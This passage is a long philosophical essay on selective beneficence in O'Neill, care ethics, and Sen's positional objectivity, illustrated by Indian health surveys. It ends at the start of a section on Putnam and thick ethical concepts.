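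In *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (2004), excerpted from a 1980 essay, O'Neill argues that other people's wants are too numerous and varied for anyone to promote them all, and that some of them conflict. She concludes, "It follows that beneficence has to be selective." By beneficence she means seeking other people's happiness by helping them achieve some of their aims. In the 1996 book, she likewise argues that we must care for some others, not for all.

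O'Neill holds that a principle can be for everybody without requiring the same treatment for everybody. To think otherwise, in her view, is to confuse universality with uniformity. A pharmacist who follows the rule "give each patient the dose that suits her weight" applies one rule to all her patients but gives them different amounts. Similarly, everyone can adopt the principle "help some of those who need it", although they will help different people in different ways.

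### Duties that nobody can claim

Philosophers traditionally call Ruth's duty not to injure people a perfect obligation and her duty to help an imperfect one. "Perfect" here means complete, in that the obligation specifies who can claim its performance. O'Neill (1996) calls justice a matter of perfect obligation in *Content II*, her chapter on principles of virtue. We all owe justice to everyone, and everyone has a matching right, which they can claim or waive even with strangers. The duty to help also binds everyone, but it leaves open whom to help, when and how much, so nobody in particular can claim the help.

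Ruth can take on further obligations through her own actions. If she promises Mr Patel that she will come at ten o'clock, he has a claim on her that the other thirty-nine don't have. If she takes a paid job with four named clients, she owes those four their visits and can't visit four other people instead because she thinks them more deserving.

An act can be a duty even when nobody has a right to claim it, though it may then seem merely kind. In *Justice without Ethics*, her lecture on receiving the Holberg Prize, O'Neill (2017) suggests why the idea of such a duty has come to seem odd. Since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, people have tended to begin with a list of rights and then ask who must respect them, which leads them only to duties that correspond to a right. If they begin by asking what they ought to do, they can also find duties that correspond to no right.

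Ruth fails in a duty of this sort if she spends her eight hours watching television every week. If she has promised Mr Patel nothing, he can't say that she owed the time to *him*, because she could have done her duty by helping others on the list. But she can no longer honestly claim to have rejected indifference, so we can criticise how she lives even if we can't name the person she has wronged. It is harder to say how much she must do. O'Neill says that a Kantian's duty is complete if she has done no injustice and her life has been "reasonably beneficent", which may mean one afternoon a week or most of her spare time.

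### Who counts

A carer could also make her task easier by leaving people off the list. Gert argued that no impartial method can decide whom a list should include. O'Neill accepts that we have no complete theory of who has moral standing, but she thinks we can often do without one by looking at what people already assume about others when they deal with them.

In the 1989 paper, O'Neill observes that the men who excluded women from justice expected those same women to use language, follow reasons and take part in elaborate traditions, "perhaps even to love, honour and obey". Merchants who thought justice stopped at the border still expected foreigners to understand an offer and keep a bargain. She calls this bad faith. If I rely on your ability to reason and act when it suits me, I can't consistently deny it when you ask for fair treatment. But she doesn't think everyone who has ever lived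 must count for everyone else. The ancient inhabitants of the Andes and the people of Anglo-Saxon England could have no dealings with one another, so neither would have acted in bad faith by leaving the other out.

Times Higher Education gives a grimmer example from the 1996 book. A Nazi torturer pretended to see Jews as less than human, but his use of instruments designed to hurt human beings showed that he knew his victims were human.

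This seems to be a real advance on Gert's position, because a critic can tell Ruth that her group is too small without occupying a view from nowhere. The critic only has to compare two things Ruth does. If Ruth asks Mrs Novak in the morning where it hurts and acts on the answer, she can't leave Mrs Novak off the list in the afternoon on the grounds that confused old women have nothing to say.

The argument works less well when people don't contradict themselves. The review mentions disputes over animals, robots and the foetus, and objects that the hardest cases are those in which people share neither a theory nor practical assumptions. Two people who disagree about abortion may each act consistently. A farmer who uses an electric goad assumes that his pigs can feel pain, much as the torturer made assumptions about his victims. It would follow that the pigs count for something, but the farmer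 need not assume that they can adopt principles, so the argument doesn't show whether he owes them what he owes his neighbours.

### Abstraction and idealization

Suppose a charity draws up Ruth's list and gives visits to the first four people who telephone each morning. Mrs Novak is deaf and never gets through, so she gets no visits, even though the rule looks impartial because it ignores everyone's name, race and religion.

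O'Neill blames this sort of result on idealization, whereas feminist critics have often blamed abstraction because it leaves out the differences between people. Abstraction means detaching some claims from others. If I abstract from whether people have a certain feature, nothing I conclude depends on whether they have it. Idealization means relying on a feature that the people concerned may not have, and the reasoning doesn't apply to those who lack it. "Visit people who need help" abstracts from whether they can use a telephone. The charity's rule assumes that they all can. Mrs Novak can't, so the rule would be unfair to her even if the staff applied it with perfect honesty.

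O'Neill finds the same mistake in Rawls. His choosers behind the veil of ignorance don't know their own social position, which is abstraction. But when he needs them to care about later generations, he suggests thinking of them as heads of families. This assumes that a family can be arranged so that one member fairly represents the interests of the rest. That assumption has been false for many women, and it hides the question of whether families are just. In *Primary Constructivism*, Roberts describes O'Neill's work in general as a reaction to theories that start from idealized conceptions of persons.

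Her critics often prefer to start from the traditions of actual communities. O'Neill rejects this too, because principles drawn from traditions that have confined women to the home or excluded foreigners will continue to do so. She would keep the principles abstract and consider people's circumstances when judging how to apply them. For example, the charity could keep its aim of visiting people in need and send somebody to knock on Mrs Novak's door.

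O'Neill may not avoid idealization herself. She tests principles by asking whether a group of agents could adopt them, and a man with advanced dementia can't adopt any. But she insists that her agents are vulnerable and neither ideally rational nor ideally independent, so her test suits most of the people on Ruth's list better than Rawls's would. People who can no longer reason at all seem to be protected only through what others assume when they care for them.

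### Noddings and Card on strangers

Nel Noddings, who made care the basis of a moral theory in 1984, also thought that nobody can care for everyone. Halwani (2003), in *Care Ethics and Virtue Ethics*, explains that for Noddings genuine caring involves engrossment and motivational displacement. In engrossment, the carer attends to another person without judging him and lets him change her. In motivational displacement, she takes on his goals and helps him pursue them. On this account, forty visits of twelve minutes would hardly be caring at all.

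Halwani stresses that this limit comes from Noddings's concept of care as well as from a shortage of time. A rich country could hire enough carers to give everyone on the list two hours, but no single carer could be engrossed in all forty people. O'Neill asks less of carers, so Ruth can help Mr Patel into the bath because he needs it, without taking up his interest in model railways.

Claudia Card asked what, on Noddings's view, we owe to people we are not in caring relations with, and answered that we owe them justice. In a crowded world, she thought, life would hardly be worth living without justice from a great many people, most of whom we will never meet. Mendus (1993), in *Different Voices, Still Lives*, adds that people may find a stranger's compassion offensive and prefer the stranger to recognise that they have a claim. She thinks that replacing justice with compassion led to some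 of the worst features of the Victorian Poor Law.

O'Neill agrees with Card and Mendus that care cannot replace justice, but she denies that they are rival ways of thinking. Anyone who applies a principle of justice has to judge particular cases, and good carers also have principles. But if justice means only that Ruth must not injure or deceive the thirty-six people she doesn't visit, it doesn't require anyone to bathe them. Card's reply is therefore incomplete unless justice also requires somebody to provide help.

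### Choosing the four

O'Neill offers Ruth some guidance in the famine essay. She says it would be nice to buy a tennis racquet to play with a friend who never has enough partners, but it is more important to help people who can hardly plan their lives at all. She also says it is better to share a cloak with someone too cold to travel than to keep a traveller company for a second mile. So Ruth should help the people on the list who can't get out of bed before those who want conversation.

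Where the needs are equally serious, O'Neill admits that Kant's theory leaves "the allocation of beneficence, unresolved". She doesn't regard this as a special defect. According to a review of a later collection of her essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that principles can rule out some acts but never pick out a single one, and that we always apply several at once. Ruth has to be honest, keep her promise to Mr Patel, avoid humiliating people, and get from one house to the next by bus. Together these may leave her only a few sensible ways to spend the day.

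The reviewer thinks O'Neill undervalues the skill of seeing a situation properly. To break bad news kindly, I have to think about what this particular listener is like and imagine how he would take my words. This seems right in Ruth's case too. A proud man may say he is managing when he hasn't eaten since yesterday, and she will choose badly if she can't tell that he is hungry.

If Ruth still can't decide between people, she could draw lots or make a rota. At four people a day, she would visit everyone within ten days, which would be enough if each person needed help only once and could wait. O'Neill's argument permits both methods but does not require either.

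Ruth's freedom to choose could also hide prejudice. Suppose ten of the forty belong to an ethnic minority and none of them is among today's four. This proves very little, because drawing lots would have had a 30 per cent chance of leaving out all ten. But if she drew lots from the same forty people on five days, the chance of leaving out all ten every time would be only about one in four hundred. If her own choices left them out on all five days, Ruth would need to explain why, even though no single day's choice looked suspicious.

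Ruth might not have noticed it. Mendus quotes Anne Phillips's warning that compassion tends to extend only to people we can understand, who are usually those most like us. Chappell (2019) cites Peter Unger's argument that many common intuitions about aid depend heavily on how noticeable the need is, which is morally irrelevant. Ruth may simply go to the people who speak her language and call out to her from the window.

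O'Neill's imperfect obligation doesn't obviously forbid this. Ruth has made twenty visits in a week, so she hardly seems indifferent to people in need, and none of the ten had a right to a visit. A defender of O'Neill could reply that she is indifferent to *those ten*. The philosopher Lillehammer distinguishes indifference that comes from giving something no thought from indifference that comes from not caring about it. A carer who thinks about all forty people and regrets that she can reach only four is not indifferent in either way, but one who never considers the ten is indifferent in the first way, however hard she works for everyone else.

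But suppose Ruth's principle is that people should look after their own kind. Everyone *could* adopt it, and in a town where each group had plenty of carers, everyone could still get care. In Ruth's town, where nearly all the carers come from the majority, it would leave the minority without help. O'Neill can object that people who depend on others for the ability to act could not all live by the principle in those conditions. That is a good objection to Ruth, but it depends on how many carers each group has, so it doesn't explain what would be wrong with the principle in the first town, where a minority patient might still resent being told to wait for a carer from his own group.

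A better answer may be that people can have a right to fair consideration without having a right to the help itself. Just as Hooker's manager must not reward people because he likes them, a carer who claims to choose by need owes everyone on the list an honest comparison of their needs. If she instead goes to the people she likes, she also deceives the others, which O'Neill's principles of justice forbid. This right would be stronger against a public service than against a neighbour who takes soup to the widow next door.

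### Triage

A utilitarian would also tell Ruth to choose. Forty short visits do no good, so she should pick the four people who would benefit most from two hours of her time, just as a doctor at a train crash picks the patients she can help most. The utilitarian may think that O'Neill's argument is needlessly complicated for such an obvious conclusion.

They would still disagree about some cases. Suppose Mrs Novak needs all eight hours today, while four other people need two hours each, and all five would benefit equally. A utilitarian would tell Ruth to help the four. O'Neill's principles don't clearly require this, because Ruth would not be indifferent to people in need if she spent the day with Mrs Novak. Korsgaard had similar trouble explaining why we should relieve five people's pain rather than one person's. Most people would expect Ruth to have a special reason for helping only one,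 so the case seems to favour the utilitarian.

O'Neill's view handles another case better. Suppose Mr Patel has spare dressings that he will give up only if Ruth promises to come back tomorrow. She could make the promise without intending to keep it and use the dressings for somebody else. If the lie did more good than harm, a utilitarian would have to approve of it. O'Neill, like Korsgaard, thinks that deceiving people treats them as mere means, so she would forbid the promise whatever good it did. Utilitarians can answer that such lies usually do more harm than good, since people stop trusting carers. But that objection depends on whether Mr Patel finds out, and he would have a complaint against Ruth even if he never did.

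O'Neill also objects, as Williams does, that utilitarians see no deep difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. In her view, Ruth may choose not to visit Mr Patel because she can't help everyone, but she may not take his dinner to feed two hungrier people.

O'Neill's other argument against utilitarians is less convincing. She says they too lack a procedure for choosing, because nobody can list all her options or foresee all their results. This is true, but Ruth only has to compare the needs of the people on her list, not find the best possible way to spend her day. Carers make such comparisons all the time without much theory.

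The reviewer in Times Higher Education complains that O'Neill leaves no room for choices where every option is wrong, and that the word "tragedy" never appears in her 1996 book. O'Neill came close to the subject earlier, in the famine essay, where she says people's duties to feed their dependants may, "tragically", be impossible to fulfil. But she thinks someone who has done her best in such conditions has done no wrong. On her view, Ruth has reason to be sorry for the thirty-six but not to feel guilty.

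### The other thirty-six

If nine more carers offered eight hours each, there would be just enough time for everyone. But if all ten chose their four people at random, without consulting one another, about fourteen of the forty would probably get no visit, while others would get two or three. No carer would have been unkind, but they would have needed someone to divide the forty people among them.

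In her 2017 lecture, O'Neill makes this point about rights to goods such as health care. Everyone can respect a right not to be injured by not injuring people, but a right to be helped remains unclear until particular people or institutions have the task of helping. She reads the United Nations covenants of 1966 as giving states second-order duties, that is, duties to assign other duties and see that people carry them out. Once a council has put Mrs Novak on a particular nurse's round, that nurse's duty to help somebody or other becomes a duty to help Mrs Novak, who then knows whom to ring if the nurse doesn't come.

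Some philosophers would say that Mrs Novak had a right to care before anyone drew up the rounds, and that this is why the council ought to draw them up. O'Neill could accept that she has a right to have the state organise something. But if the state is too poor or unwilling to do so, telling Mrs Novak that she has had the right all along doesn't help her much. O'Neill compares relying on states to protect rights with asking foxes to look after hen houses. In *Justice across Boundaries*, she argues that competent bodies other than states may have to take on some of these obligations. In the 1989 paper, she notes that a poor country may be unable to pay for basic health care out of its own taxes, so if justice requires that care, justice must extend across borders.

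It is less clear that her principles of justice *do* require it. Failing to visit someone is not the same as injuring her, and O'Neill mostly treats neglect as a failure of virtue. Her best argument is that neglected people are easy to exploit. A woman who hasn't eaten for two days may sign away her house to the first person who offers to look after her. In the famine essay, O'Neill says that an apparent sale can be coercive when one party is desperate. In the 1989 paper, she adds that agreement makes an arrangement legitimate only if the people it constrains could have refused or renegotiated it. So if people's agreement is to make an arrangement legitimate, institutions must make sure those people are not desperate. This supports a guaranteed minimum of food and care, though perhaps not the full two hours.

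The same test applies to Ruth. Mendus quotes *Growing Older*, a 1981 British government paper that described the primary sources of care for elderly people as "informal and voluntary". She argues that in practice this meant relying on women instead of the state. If Ruth visits four people a day because no one else will, and can't stop without leaving them helpless, her care is hardly voluntary. A fair system would have to let her say no, and it would then have to send somebody else.

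It would also have to find the people who are not on her list. Some of those in greatest need may never have asked for a visit, because they are ashamed, don't know they could have one, or have been ill for so long that they think it is normal.

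## Health surveys in India: Sen on objectivity from a position

A council trying to find the people missing from Ruth's list might start by asking everyone in the district about their health. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, gave a reason to doubt such answers. Life expectancy at birth in the Indian state of Kerala was then more than 70 years, compared with an Indian average of 57. Yet in health surveys, people in Kerala reported by far the most illness in the country. In Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, which had some of the worst schools and health services, people reported very little illness despite extremely high death rates.

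Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen of the Harvard School of Public Health had recently extended the comparison to the United States, disease by disease. For most illnesses, Americans reported even higher rates than people in Kerala. Anyone relying only on these reports would conclude that the United States was the least healthy of these places and Bihar and Uttar Pradesh the healthiest.

Suppose a health minister divided money for clinics among states in proportion to reported illness. He would be impartial in Gert's sense, because he would apply the same rule to every state without caring which gained. But he would send most of the money to the places that needed it least. His mistake would be in the choice of R, because he should treat states alike when they have the same amount of illness, rather than when they report the same amount.

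Sen wanted to explain how people in Bihar could honestly give answers about their health that made sense from their position but were still misleading. He did not think the answers were worthless.

### The moon and the coin

If I say that the moon looks small from where I am, anyone else who stood here could confirm it, so my remark is more than a personal feeling. It is consistent with what astronomers know about the moon's mass, and with the fact that the moon looked big to Neil Armstrong when he stepped onto it. Sen calls such a judgement positionally objective, meaning that anyone who observed from the same specified position would make it. A position need not be a place. Dumitru (2018), in *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity*, gives the example of a short-sighted professor who does not know that a student in the back row is cheating. Her belief depends on her eyesight but not on who she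 is, because the student would believe the same if he had her eyes and stood at her desk.

A subjective judgement, by contrast, depends on the particular person. Sen takes two marks of subjectivity from the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which are having its source in the mind and being peculiar to an individual. His example of the first is an honest racist who is convinced that members of some race have terrible defects of character, although he has never tried to observe any of them. He has made the belief up, even though observation is plainly relevant to it. A judgement has the second mark when other people in the observer's position cannot see what he saw.

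A judgement is trans-positionally objective if someone reached it by comparing views from several positions and combining them critically. Astronomers did this when they worked out the size of the moon. Sen contrasts his account with Nagel's suggestion that a view is more objective the less it relies on the individual's make-up and position. He finds that suggestion fruitful but misleading, since every observation comes from somewhere, and people have to construct any "view from nowhere" out of views from particular places. Nagel could accept this, because his method also begins with how things appear to someone. Sen's more distinctive claim is that we sometimes want to know how things look from a particular position.

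He illustrates this with a bet. You toss a coin that we both regard as fair, look at it, cover it with your hand, and ask what odds I would accept on heads. I would be silly to take very poor odds because I felt lucky. A scientist who wanted to know how the coin had landed would rightly give your view priority over mine, but I can't see what you see. Anyone in my position ought to treat heads and tails as equally likely, even though one of them has already come up. I need objectivity *from my position*, which is different from both my hunch and the truth about the coin.

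### How an honest answer misleads

Two hypothetical women, Lakshmi in Kerala and Sunita in Bihar, have the same high blood pressure. Lakshmi can read and lives near a clinic. When she felt tired, she saw a nurse, who diagnosed high blood pressure and gave her tablets. Sunita feels just as tired, but so do most of the women she knows, and she has never seen a nurse. When a surveyor asks each woman whether she has any illness, Lakshmi says yes and Sunita says no.

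Each woman answers as most people in her circumstances would, but the surveyor has counted one sick woman where there are two. The clinic has made Lakshmi more aware of illness, and its tablets will probably help her live longer. Sen argues that this happened across Kerala, which had much higher literacy than the rest of India and the most extensive public health services. He therefore sees no real mystery in the figures.

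Sen does not conclude that we should always believe the doctor over the patient. A headache or nausea is part of being ill, and a doctor can hardly diagnose a pain that the patient does not feel. People have more authority about some parts of their health than about others.

Sen found the same pattern between men and women. Indian women did systematically worse than men in mortality, literacy and nutrition-related diseases, yet surveys in rural India had typically not found that women saw themselves as unfairly treated. Some people took this as proof that there was no real inequality, and even suggested that anyone who raised the subject was planting an alien idea in harmonious villages. According to Sen's lecture, Indian women tended to have higher death rates than men at every age from a few months after birth until about 35 or 40, but they reported no more illness than men, and sometimes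 much less. In a survey of Bengal in 1944, just after the famine, hardly any widows said they were in "indifferent health", while a great many widowers did.

The Bengal answers would not show much by themselves, because the widowers may really have been in worse health. We also can't tell from them whether a widow failed to notice that she was ill or noticed and thought it was not her place to complain. Sen's case depends mainly on the death rates, which nobody's outlook can explain away. He adds that women and girls used hospitals less than men and boys did, even in major cities, so they were less likely to learn that they were ill and less likely to recover. He also thinks the belief in harmony helped sustain the inequality. Families seldom bargain openly over who gets what, and people who regard the customary division as fair will not ask for a different one.

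### Later tests of Sen's claim

If Sen is right, one might expect the least educated Indians to report the least illness. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using large national samples from the National Family Health Survey of 1998–99 and the National Sample Surveys of 1995–96 and 2004. They looked at four yes-or-no measures: any illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and poor overall health. After statistical adjustment, people with no education reported more ill health than the most educated on all four, as one would expect if the answers reflected real differences in health. The researchers therefore called for a less dismissive view of self-reported health.

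This is good evidence against the crude version of Sen's claim, that deprived people simply fail to notice they are ill. It also counts against his remark that privileged people frequently report more illness. But it does not show that people at different levels of education report illness equally well. Suppose that 60 in every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of them report it, while 25 in every 100 educated people are ill and four-fifths report it. A surveyor would count 30 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. He would correctly conclude that the uneducated are less healthy, but would put the gap at 10 cases when it is 35.

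To find out how much people under-report illness, researchers have to examine the same people they survey. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's answers with their diagnostic test results for hypertension and lung disease. The answers substantially understated how common both conditions were. Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India*, compared self-reported diagnoses with standardized measures and warned that unequal access to health care biases the self-reports. Subramanian had defended self-reports in 2009.

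These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person can tell a surveyor she was sick last week without ever having met a doctor, but she is unlikely to know she has high blood pressure unless someone has measured it. So answers about recent sickness may show the health gap between rich and poor fairly well, while answers about diagnoses partly reflect who has a clinic nearby. This fits Sen's distinction between a headache and a condition that only a doctor can find.

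Some evidence also supports Sen's claim that position affects how women in particular see their health. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared elderly people's ratings of their health with more objective indicators of disability and illness from the 1995–96 survey. They divided people by sex, education, region, and urban or rural residence, and found that region generally had a significant effect on women's perceptions. However, *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India*, which covers surveys from 1995 to 2014, includes a warning that educated and health-conscious people may report too much illness. If so, Kerala's higher rate of reported illness may be partly due to over-reporting.

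None of these studies repeated Sen's comparison between states, so his explanation of Kerala could be right even if education has a different effect within a state. But the minister with money for clinics should not ignore the questionnaires. He should find out which questions people in different positions can answer accurately.

### A frightened man and an umbrella

Sen's definition has the awkward consequence that a mistake can be positionally objective if we describe the observer's position in enough detail. Suppose a terrified man sees somebody holding a rolled umbrella and takes it for a gun. His belief isn't objective in the trans-positional sense, because the other person has no gun. If we describe his position only as standing a few yards away in good light, his belief isn't positionally objective either, because most people standing there would see an umbrella. But we could also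 include his terror, his poor nerves and everything else that influenced what he saw. If his perception had causes, anyone with exactly those characteristics would also have seen a gun, so his mistake is positionally objective on that description.

Any prejudice could be made to count as objective in the same way. Sen imagines a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe women lack the skills. If we specify a man's schooling, upbringing and tendency to conform in enough detail, we can find a position from which he was bound to think women were inferior. Showing that sexism is objective from the position of a thoroughly sexist man would be a poor defence of it.

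Sen accepts that such a description is possible, and even useful for understanding why the man believes what he does. But he denies that it makes the belief objective from the ordinary position of living in that society. Many people could live there and think otherwise, and some probably do. A critic can therefore reject the belief from within the society, without appealing to what foreigners think. Sen says much the same about rural Indian women. Their lack of a sense of deprivation may be objective from a very fully specified position, but not from the general position of a rural Indian woman.

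This reply saves the concept from absurdity, but Sen still has to say how fully to describe a position. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, point out that his definition of a position risks being trivial or circular, because if a position includes whatever affects a person's judgement, anyone in that position would judge alike. They report that in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) Sen limited positions to general conditions, "particularly non-mental" ones, that can apply systematically to different observers. That rules out the frightened man's terror but doesn't clearly rule out a sexist schooling, which is a general condition that affects many people.

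The right description probably depends on why we are asking. A historian explaining the man's belief should include his schooling, but an employer who wants to know whether women can do the job should leave it out, because the schooling is one of the things whose reliability is in doubt. Sen suggests that the distinction bears on the "reasonable man" that lawyers often appeal to. If the frightened man had hit the owner of the umbrella, a court might ask what a reasonable person would have seen in that light, but the answer would not help if the reasonable person had to share all his fears.

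### Macbeth's view of Duncan's death

Sen thinks people's positions can affect what they know, and also how they ought to value what has happened, even when they know the same facts.

Williams and Nagel argued that consequentialists cannot explain why killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a killing, since somebody is murdered either way. Sen replies that they assume, without saying so, that everybody must value the same state of affairs in the same way, and he sees no reason why a consequentialist should accept this. When Macbeth says that "Duncan is in his grave", he is talking about a guest he murdered. He and Lady Macbeth have reason to view that death differently from how others can, even others who share all their moral principles. Similarly, because Othello strangled Desdemona, he is not free to regard her body as a bystander might.

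Sen therefore proposes a consequentialism in which the value of an outcome depends partly on one's role in it. The outcome has to include the actions that led to it, so "Duncan is dead" becomes "Duncan is dead and Macbeth killed him". Sen says there is no particular reason to leave those actions out.

We can apply the proposal to Jim, whom the captain invited to shoot one captive so that the other nineteen could go free. Suppose that each death by another person's hand has a badness of 1 for Jim, and that a killing of his own has a badness of *w*. If he refuses, the outcome has a badness of 20. If he shoots, it has a badness of *w*. So:

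*Jim should shoot if w is less than 20, and refuse if w is more than 20.*

A utilitarian sets *w* at 1. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting others kill might set it at 10. Jim would then have a strong reason not to shoot, but the nineteen lives would still outweigh it, which matches Williams's own reaction to the case. Consequentialists can also use a high *w* to explain why you shouldn't twist a child's arm to prevent someone else from inflicting a slightly worse injury.

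They have more difficulty if Jim would be the killer either way. Suppose he knows that unless he murders one person today, he will murder two people tomorrow. One murder is then the better outcome even from his position, so it seems he should commit it. Most people who think murder is wrong would tell him not to do it today and to get help before tomorrow. Sen could give special weight to what Jim is doing now, but then the value of an outcome would depend on the time as well as on the person.

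### Regan's objection

Sen first set out this view in a 1982 article, without firmly endorsing it. The legal philosopher Donald Regan replied in *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983), granting that the view is consistent and can apply to everyone alike. A theory would be arbitrary if it required Jones to value wilderness and Smith to value power stations for no reason, but it is not arbitrary to require each parent to favour their own child. Regan objects that the view leaves consequentialists without their usual explanation of why acts are right.

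Sen had compared moral evaluation to looking at Mount Everest, which may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east. Regan accepts this about Everest, because different patterns of light reach the two viewers. But suppose Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg. Jones thinks it is terrible, while Smith thinks it is a pity but not as bad as Jones makes out. They are considering the same broken leg, and Regan can find no "moral light" that reaches them differently. He can understand the idea that Jones ought to *care* more than Smith does, but he thinks this is different from the leg's being worse from where Jones stands.

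Even if Regan concedes that outcomes can be good from one position and bad from another, he still asks why Jones should bring about what is good from his own position and not what is good from Smith's. Jones will naturally say that the position is his own. But he can truly say both that the broken leg is terrible from the position of Tommy's father and that it isn't so bad from somebody else's. These two judgements don't determine which one he should act on. If he answers that each person should act on the judgement from his own position, he has added a rule about right action that he did not derive from the goodness of outcomes.

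Regan also objects to the theory's practical results. Suppose Jones can help either Tommy or Smith's son John, and asks Smith for advice. According to the theory, Jones should help Tommy. But Smith should value John's welfare more, so he should advise Jones to help John, even though he knows this would be wrong for Jones. Like Parfit's two parents, Jones and Smith can also each follow the theory successfully and both do worse by its standards.

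Sen replied in 1983, in a passage Gilardone and Baujard quote, that a person "is not free to choose the position from which he should evaluate the states". He had already said in 1982 that the problem isn't a failure of imagination. One of the positions in Macbeth's situation is his alone, even though he may be able to imagine how the murder looks to a servant.

This seems right about Macbeth, who would be evading something if he chose to look at the murder as a servant might. But it does not quite answer Regan, who accepted that people occupy their own positions and asked why that should decide what they do. The best explanation seems to be that Macbeth is responsible for the killing and the servant is not. If so, his responsibility explains both why he shouldn't have killed Duncan and why the death should look worse to him, so the fact that it looks worse explains little. Sen has found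 a way to describe agent-relative morality in terms of consequences, but this does not explain why there is special reason not to kill.

Douglas Portmore argued that a later version of the proposal lets people respect common moral prohibitions and still hold that they may always bring about the best available outcome. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, raises a related objection, denying that the proposal has this advantage. The idea that people may always bring about the best outcome is attractive largely because "best" seems to mean simply best. It is much less clear why anyone should find it compelling that Jim may always do what is best-relative-to-Jim.

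None of this affects Sen's explanation of the health surveys. Lakshmi and Sunita differ in what they can find out about the same kind of fact. A nurse with the right equipment can show that Sunita is mistaken, but nobody can show Macbeth or the servant to be mistaken in this way.

### Whether some positions reveal more

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the feminist standpoint theorist Harding (1993) argues that researchers can learn more about a society if they start from the lives of people at the bottom of it. Standpoint theorists hold nearly the opposite of what Sen's examples might suggest, that poor women are badly placed to understand their own situation. Harding opposes the pretence of seeing everything from no position, which the historian of science Donna Haraway called the "God-trick". Haraway proposed instead "situated knowledges", which bear the marks of their time and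 place but can still describe a real world faithfully.

Harding thinks the usual standard of objectivity is too weak because having different researchers repeat an experiment will usually expose a prejudice that only one of them has, but not one they all share. Her standard of "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own assumptions and social position as critically as they examine the people they study. She argues that they can only do this properly with the help of perspectives that their profession has left out.

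She borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. In many societies, women do most of the work of looking after bodies and houses, which leaves men of the ruling groups free for abstract work. The better the women do it, the less those men notice that it is work. Such men might design a health survey with great care and never ask who lifts the bedridden grandmother, which is probably the first thing someone would ask if they started from the daughter-in-law's day.

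Harding rejects relativism. She thinks some social positions are better starting points than others, and that earlier scientists' sexist claims about women were false. She does not think that oppressed people are always right, or that nobody else can understand their lives. Hegel, for example, wrote about masters and slaves without having been a slave. On her view, marginal lives supply better questions, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the decisions of officials.

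This removes most of the apparent conflict with Sen. Sunita's position may hide the truth when a researcher asks her whether she is ill. But he can start from her life without relying on her opinion of it if he asks why women like her so rarely get to a hospital. He would then look at the distance, the fare, her husband's permission and what her family counts as an illness. Sen asked questions of this kind when he compared women's answers with their death rates.

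Harding's stronger claim is harder to establish. She says that unexamined dominant positions limit people's understanding more than other positions do, because people in them have little reason to ask critical questions. That is plausible for housework and caste, but the Bengal widows were very marginal, and their position apparently did not make them critical. It may also be hard to say whose life is marginal. Harding recognises that women's lives conflict with one another, and a poor widow may see things differently from her daughter-in-law, over whom she has some power. Kukla (2008) says that which standpoint gives the most objective view of a particular matter is at least as much an empirical question as a conceptual one. This seems the safest version of the theory. On this version, we should expect a nurse to know more about blood pressure and a daughter-in-law to know more about lifting,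 but we should check both expectations.

### Combining what people say

Sen calls the step from many positional views to a trans-positional one "discriminating aggregation". He compares it to the problem in social choice theory of combining individual rankings into a collective one, with positions in place of individuals. He does not promise that there will always be an answer, or only one. He suggests, as one possible criterion, giving priority to a view that helps tie the others together coherently.

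Coherence alone can't be enough, because the belief that village families were harmonious fit what wives and husbands said and how everyone behaved at dinner, but not the number of women who died. So whoever combines the views needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the outlook in question. Deaths are useful because a woman's expectations about her health don't affect whether she is counted as dead, although officials may still fail to record her death.

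The person combining the views also needs a reason for each weight. Suppose 24 per cent of adults in one state and 20 per cent in another say they have high blood pressure. Nurses then test a sample and find that four-fifths of those with the condition in the first state know about it, but only two-fifths in the second. If nobody reports it by mistake, the true figures are 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 per cent and 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 per cent. A surveyor who relied on the answers alone would have wrongly concluded that high blood pressure was more common in the first state. The correction treats people in both states alike because it uses the same test for everyone and adjusts for what each group was able to know.

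It is harder to find an equivalent of the nurses when people disagree about what is fair. According to Gilardone and Baujard, Sen relies on public reasoning, in which people learn more about one another's circumstances and may come to feel differently about them. They think he says too little about what this communication has to be like. It would matter, for example, who was invited and whether Sunita could speak without her husband in the room. Dumitru argues that feminists who use Sen's idea should look beyond national borders, and Sen looked to Adam Smith's impartial spectator for a way to bring in outsiders.

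Suppose Sunita learns that girls in her district die more often than boys, and that their parents take them to hospital less. If she then decides that the custom is wrong, we have good reason to think her earlier approval depended on not knowing these facts. But she may still say that sons should come first. A surveyor who dismissed her answer merely because it differed from his own would be doing what Sen's racist does, and he could dismiss anyone in the same way. He needs a reason that he would accept if someone used it against him, such as that her answer leaves out what the girls themselves stand to lose. Sunita can reply that she was once a girl in that village and knows what they lose better than he does. They would then disagree about how much a daughter's life should count against a son's, which medical tests cannot settle.

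## Calling a ruler cruel: Putnam on facts, values and standpoints

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argued that much of what we say about people doesn't divide into facts and values. Many people would divide Sunita's disagreements with the surveyor this way. They would say the one about her blood pressure is about facts, while the one about sons and daughters is only about values, where nobody is right or wrong. One of Putnam's examples of a statement that doesn't fit this division is a historian's claim that a certain monarch was exceptionally cruel.

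Suppose a medieval king put down a rebellion and ordered his soldiers to cut off the right hands of two hundred prisoners. A historian writes, "The king was cruel, and his cruelty provoked a second rebellion." She is describing him, because her readers learn what sort of thing he did and why his subjects rebelled again. She is also criticising him, and could hardly add that he was a good man without explaining herself. Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty, bravery, rudeness and chastity thick ethical concepts, because people use them to describe and evaluate at once. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, give much less information about what somebody did.

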